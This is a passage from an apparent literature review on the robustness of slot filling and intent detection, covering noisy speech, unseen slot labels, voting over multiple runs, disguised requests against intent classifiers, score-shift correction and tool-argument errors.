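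They tested several systems on held-out scripted calls and on 80 real calls with different sound quality. They split the turns in the real calls into those whose slot labels occurred in training and those with only new labels. The table shows F1 with credit for partial matches.

| System | Scripted calls | Real calls, seen labels | Real calls, unseen labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text model on correct transcripts | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
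| Speech recogniser, then text model | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Speech language model | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Same, trained on extra tasks | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2-Audio, fine-tuned | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2-Audio, prompted only | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

The speech model almost matched the two-stage system on scripted calls but fell far behind on real ones, trailing by 20 points on unseen labels. Also training it on transcription and spoken instructions narrowed that gap to 15 points. After fine-tuning, Qwen2-Audio, a larger model already trained on a lot of audio, did better than the two-stage system. The two-stage system used a small recogniser and a small language model, so a larger version might also have done better.

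This experiment is unusual in combining noisy input with unseen slots. In the first two rows, recognition errors lowered scores by 25 points on seen labels and 15 on unseen ones. With correct transcripts, scores were 23 points lower on unseen labels than on seen ones. The two-stage system lost 38 points in total on unseen labels, less than the 48 expected if the 25-point and 23-point losses added up. This suggests that the losses partly overlap, but the estimate is rough because the seen and unseen groups contain different turns.

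GPT-4o labelled all the data, and people checked only a small part of its work. This matters for unseen labels, where the text model found 85% of the slots but only 54% of its answers matched GPT-4o's. Some of the answers that didn't match may still have been reasonable. Scores also varied by about two points between training runs, which is too little to affect the main gaps.

*Slot Filling as a Reasoning Task for SpeechLLMs* (2025) trains speech models to work through intermediate steps before giving the slots, with the steps modelled on how a human annotator might proceed.

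### Voting over several answers

Current frontier models appear to have no published results on Noise-SF or on the altered versions of ATIS, SNIPS and MASSIVE. Recent studies mostly use small open models or test related tasks.

Chen and Chen (2026), in *SFL-MTSC*, address a problem specific to generated answers, which is that a model can give different slots each time it processes the same request. They run the model five times with different amounts of randomness and combine the answers. Their system first groups answers with the same domain and intent, and then measures how similar their slots are:

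$$\mathrm{sim} = \alpha \,\frac{|s_a \cap s_b|}{|s_a \cup s_b|} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{|v_a \cap v_b|}{|v_a \cup v_b|},$$

where $s_a$ and $s_b$ are the two sets of slot names with their values, $v_a$ and $v_b$ are the sets of values alone, and $\alpha$ is 0.3. Suppose one answer to the Portsmouth request calls Paul Smith the "artist" and another calls him the "singer", while both give the same track. They share one of three name–value pairs and both values, so their similarity is $0.3 \times \frac{1}{3} + 0.7 \times 1 = 0.8$. This is above the threshold of 0.55, so the system treats them as versions of the same answer. It keeps groups supported by at least three of the five runs and settles the slot names by majority vote.

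Chen and Chen tested voting on MAC-SLU, a set of Chinese requests to in-car assistants that can contain up to four intents. With a simple prompt, voting raised the slot F1 of Qwen3-4B from 29.4 to 58.3 but lowered intent accuracy from 46.8 to 44.2. The best of the more structured prompts scored 52.7 without voting and 52.2 with it, so voting mainly compensated for a poor prompt. Every system got fewer than 5% of requests entirely right. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which took the audio directly, never exceeded a slot F1 of 11.3.

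"Robust" in the title of Chen and Chen's paper refers to consistency between runs. Voting over five runs can still return a wrong answer, because all five may make the same error on a typo. In one comparison, Chen and Chen replaced the correct text with Whisper speech recognition transcripts, and Qwen3-4B's slot F1 with voting fell from 58.3 to 49.5.

### Disguised requests

In *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs*, Chen, Yang and Hayou (2026) tried to mislead intent classifiers that sort prompts into mathematics, code and general text so that a system can send each prompt to a suitable model. They had GPT-4o rewrite 500 mathematics problems to look like programming tasks, in three versions. The easiest changed the vocabulary, the next also changed the structure, and the hardest presented the problem as a different kind of text, such as a bug report.

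The trained classifiers were small networks that took a language model's internal vectors as input. The training-free classifiers compared simple statistics of those vectors with typical values for each class. VecStat uses the mean and variance of every dimension, while NormStat uses only vector lengths. The table shows the percentage of disguised problems recognised as mathematics.

| Classifier | Vocabulary | Structure | Kind of text |
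|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted | 98 | 98 | 64 |
| GPT-5-Nano, prompted | 93 | 64 | 34 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on average vector | 11.7 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on last vector | 61.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, NormStat | 92.3 | 80.7 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B, VecStat | 70.9 | 32.3 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that training-free methods are more robust to such disguises. They suggest that trained classifiers learn to separate subjects by vocabulary, so programming terms lead them to classify a mathematics problem as code. NormStat's high scores are weaker evidence of robustness than VecStat's. With Qwen3-32B, NormStat recognised only 25% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard programming test, as code, and a classifier that often fails to recognise code will also resist a disguise that imitates it. VecStat recognised 99% of the same problems, so this weakness does not explain its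 advantage over the trained classifiers.

GPT-5 did much better than the small classifiers but still misclassified more than a third of the hardest set. It is no longer OpenAI's newest model. The experiment did not involve slots, and its three broad classes are easier to tell apart than the 60 intents in MASSIVE.

### A correction for shifted scores

In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on prompts with typos, invisible characters and changed formats. They found that random changes often shift a model's internal scores in a consistent direction. For example, suppose a score above 0 means "yes", the correct answer, and a clean prompt scores 1. If typos lower the score by 1.5 on average, a typical misspelled version scores −0.5 and gets the wrong answer.

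Their simplest remedy subtracts a constant $b$ from the score $M(x)$:

$$M^*(x) = M(x) - b.$$

In the example, $b = -1.5$ would bring the typical score back to 1. The method needs no correct labels and little computation, but it cannot help if typos raise scores for some prompts and lower them for others. Zhou and colleagues tested it on classification tasks where the first word of the answer decides the result. A slot-filling answer contains many words, and each could need a different correction.

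### Slots as tool arguments

Many assistants now use language models that call tools. The model has to choose a tool, which resembles intent detection, and then find the tool's arguments in the request, which is much like slot filling. A music tool, for example, might take a track, an artist and a service, each with a name and description.

In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) tested seven models on 15,456 tasks with 16 tools. They made requests indirect, vague, distracting or contradictory. In separate tests, they altered the tools' names and descriptions, the results the tools returned, and the conditions under which the tools ran. A call counted as successful only if the tool, every argument and the final result were right. A program traced each failed call to its earliest error, so wrong arguments caused by choosing the wrong tool did not count as an argument error.

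These changes lowered success substantially, but corrupted tool results did the most damage, so misreading the user was not the models' main weakness. Combining changes also had effects that Zheng and colleagues could not predict from the separate tests.

Their scoring treats a request's original arguments as the correct answer even after an alteration has made the request vague or contradictory. A good assistant might then ask the user what they meant, but this test would count that as a failure to call the tool.

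Tool calls also allow another kind of slot error, in which the model finds the right value but gives the argument the wrong name. *Beyond Fluent Generation* (2026) cites HammerBench, a 2025 test of mobile assistants in which these errors were a prominent cause of failure. It also cites work from the same year showing that natural variation in users' wording affects how well models call tools.
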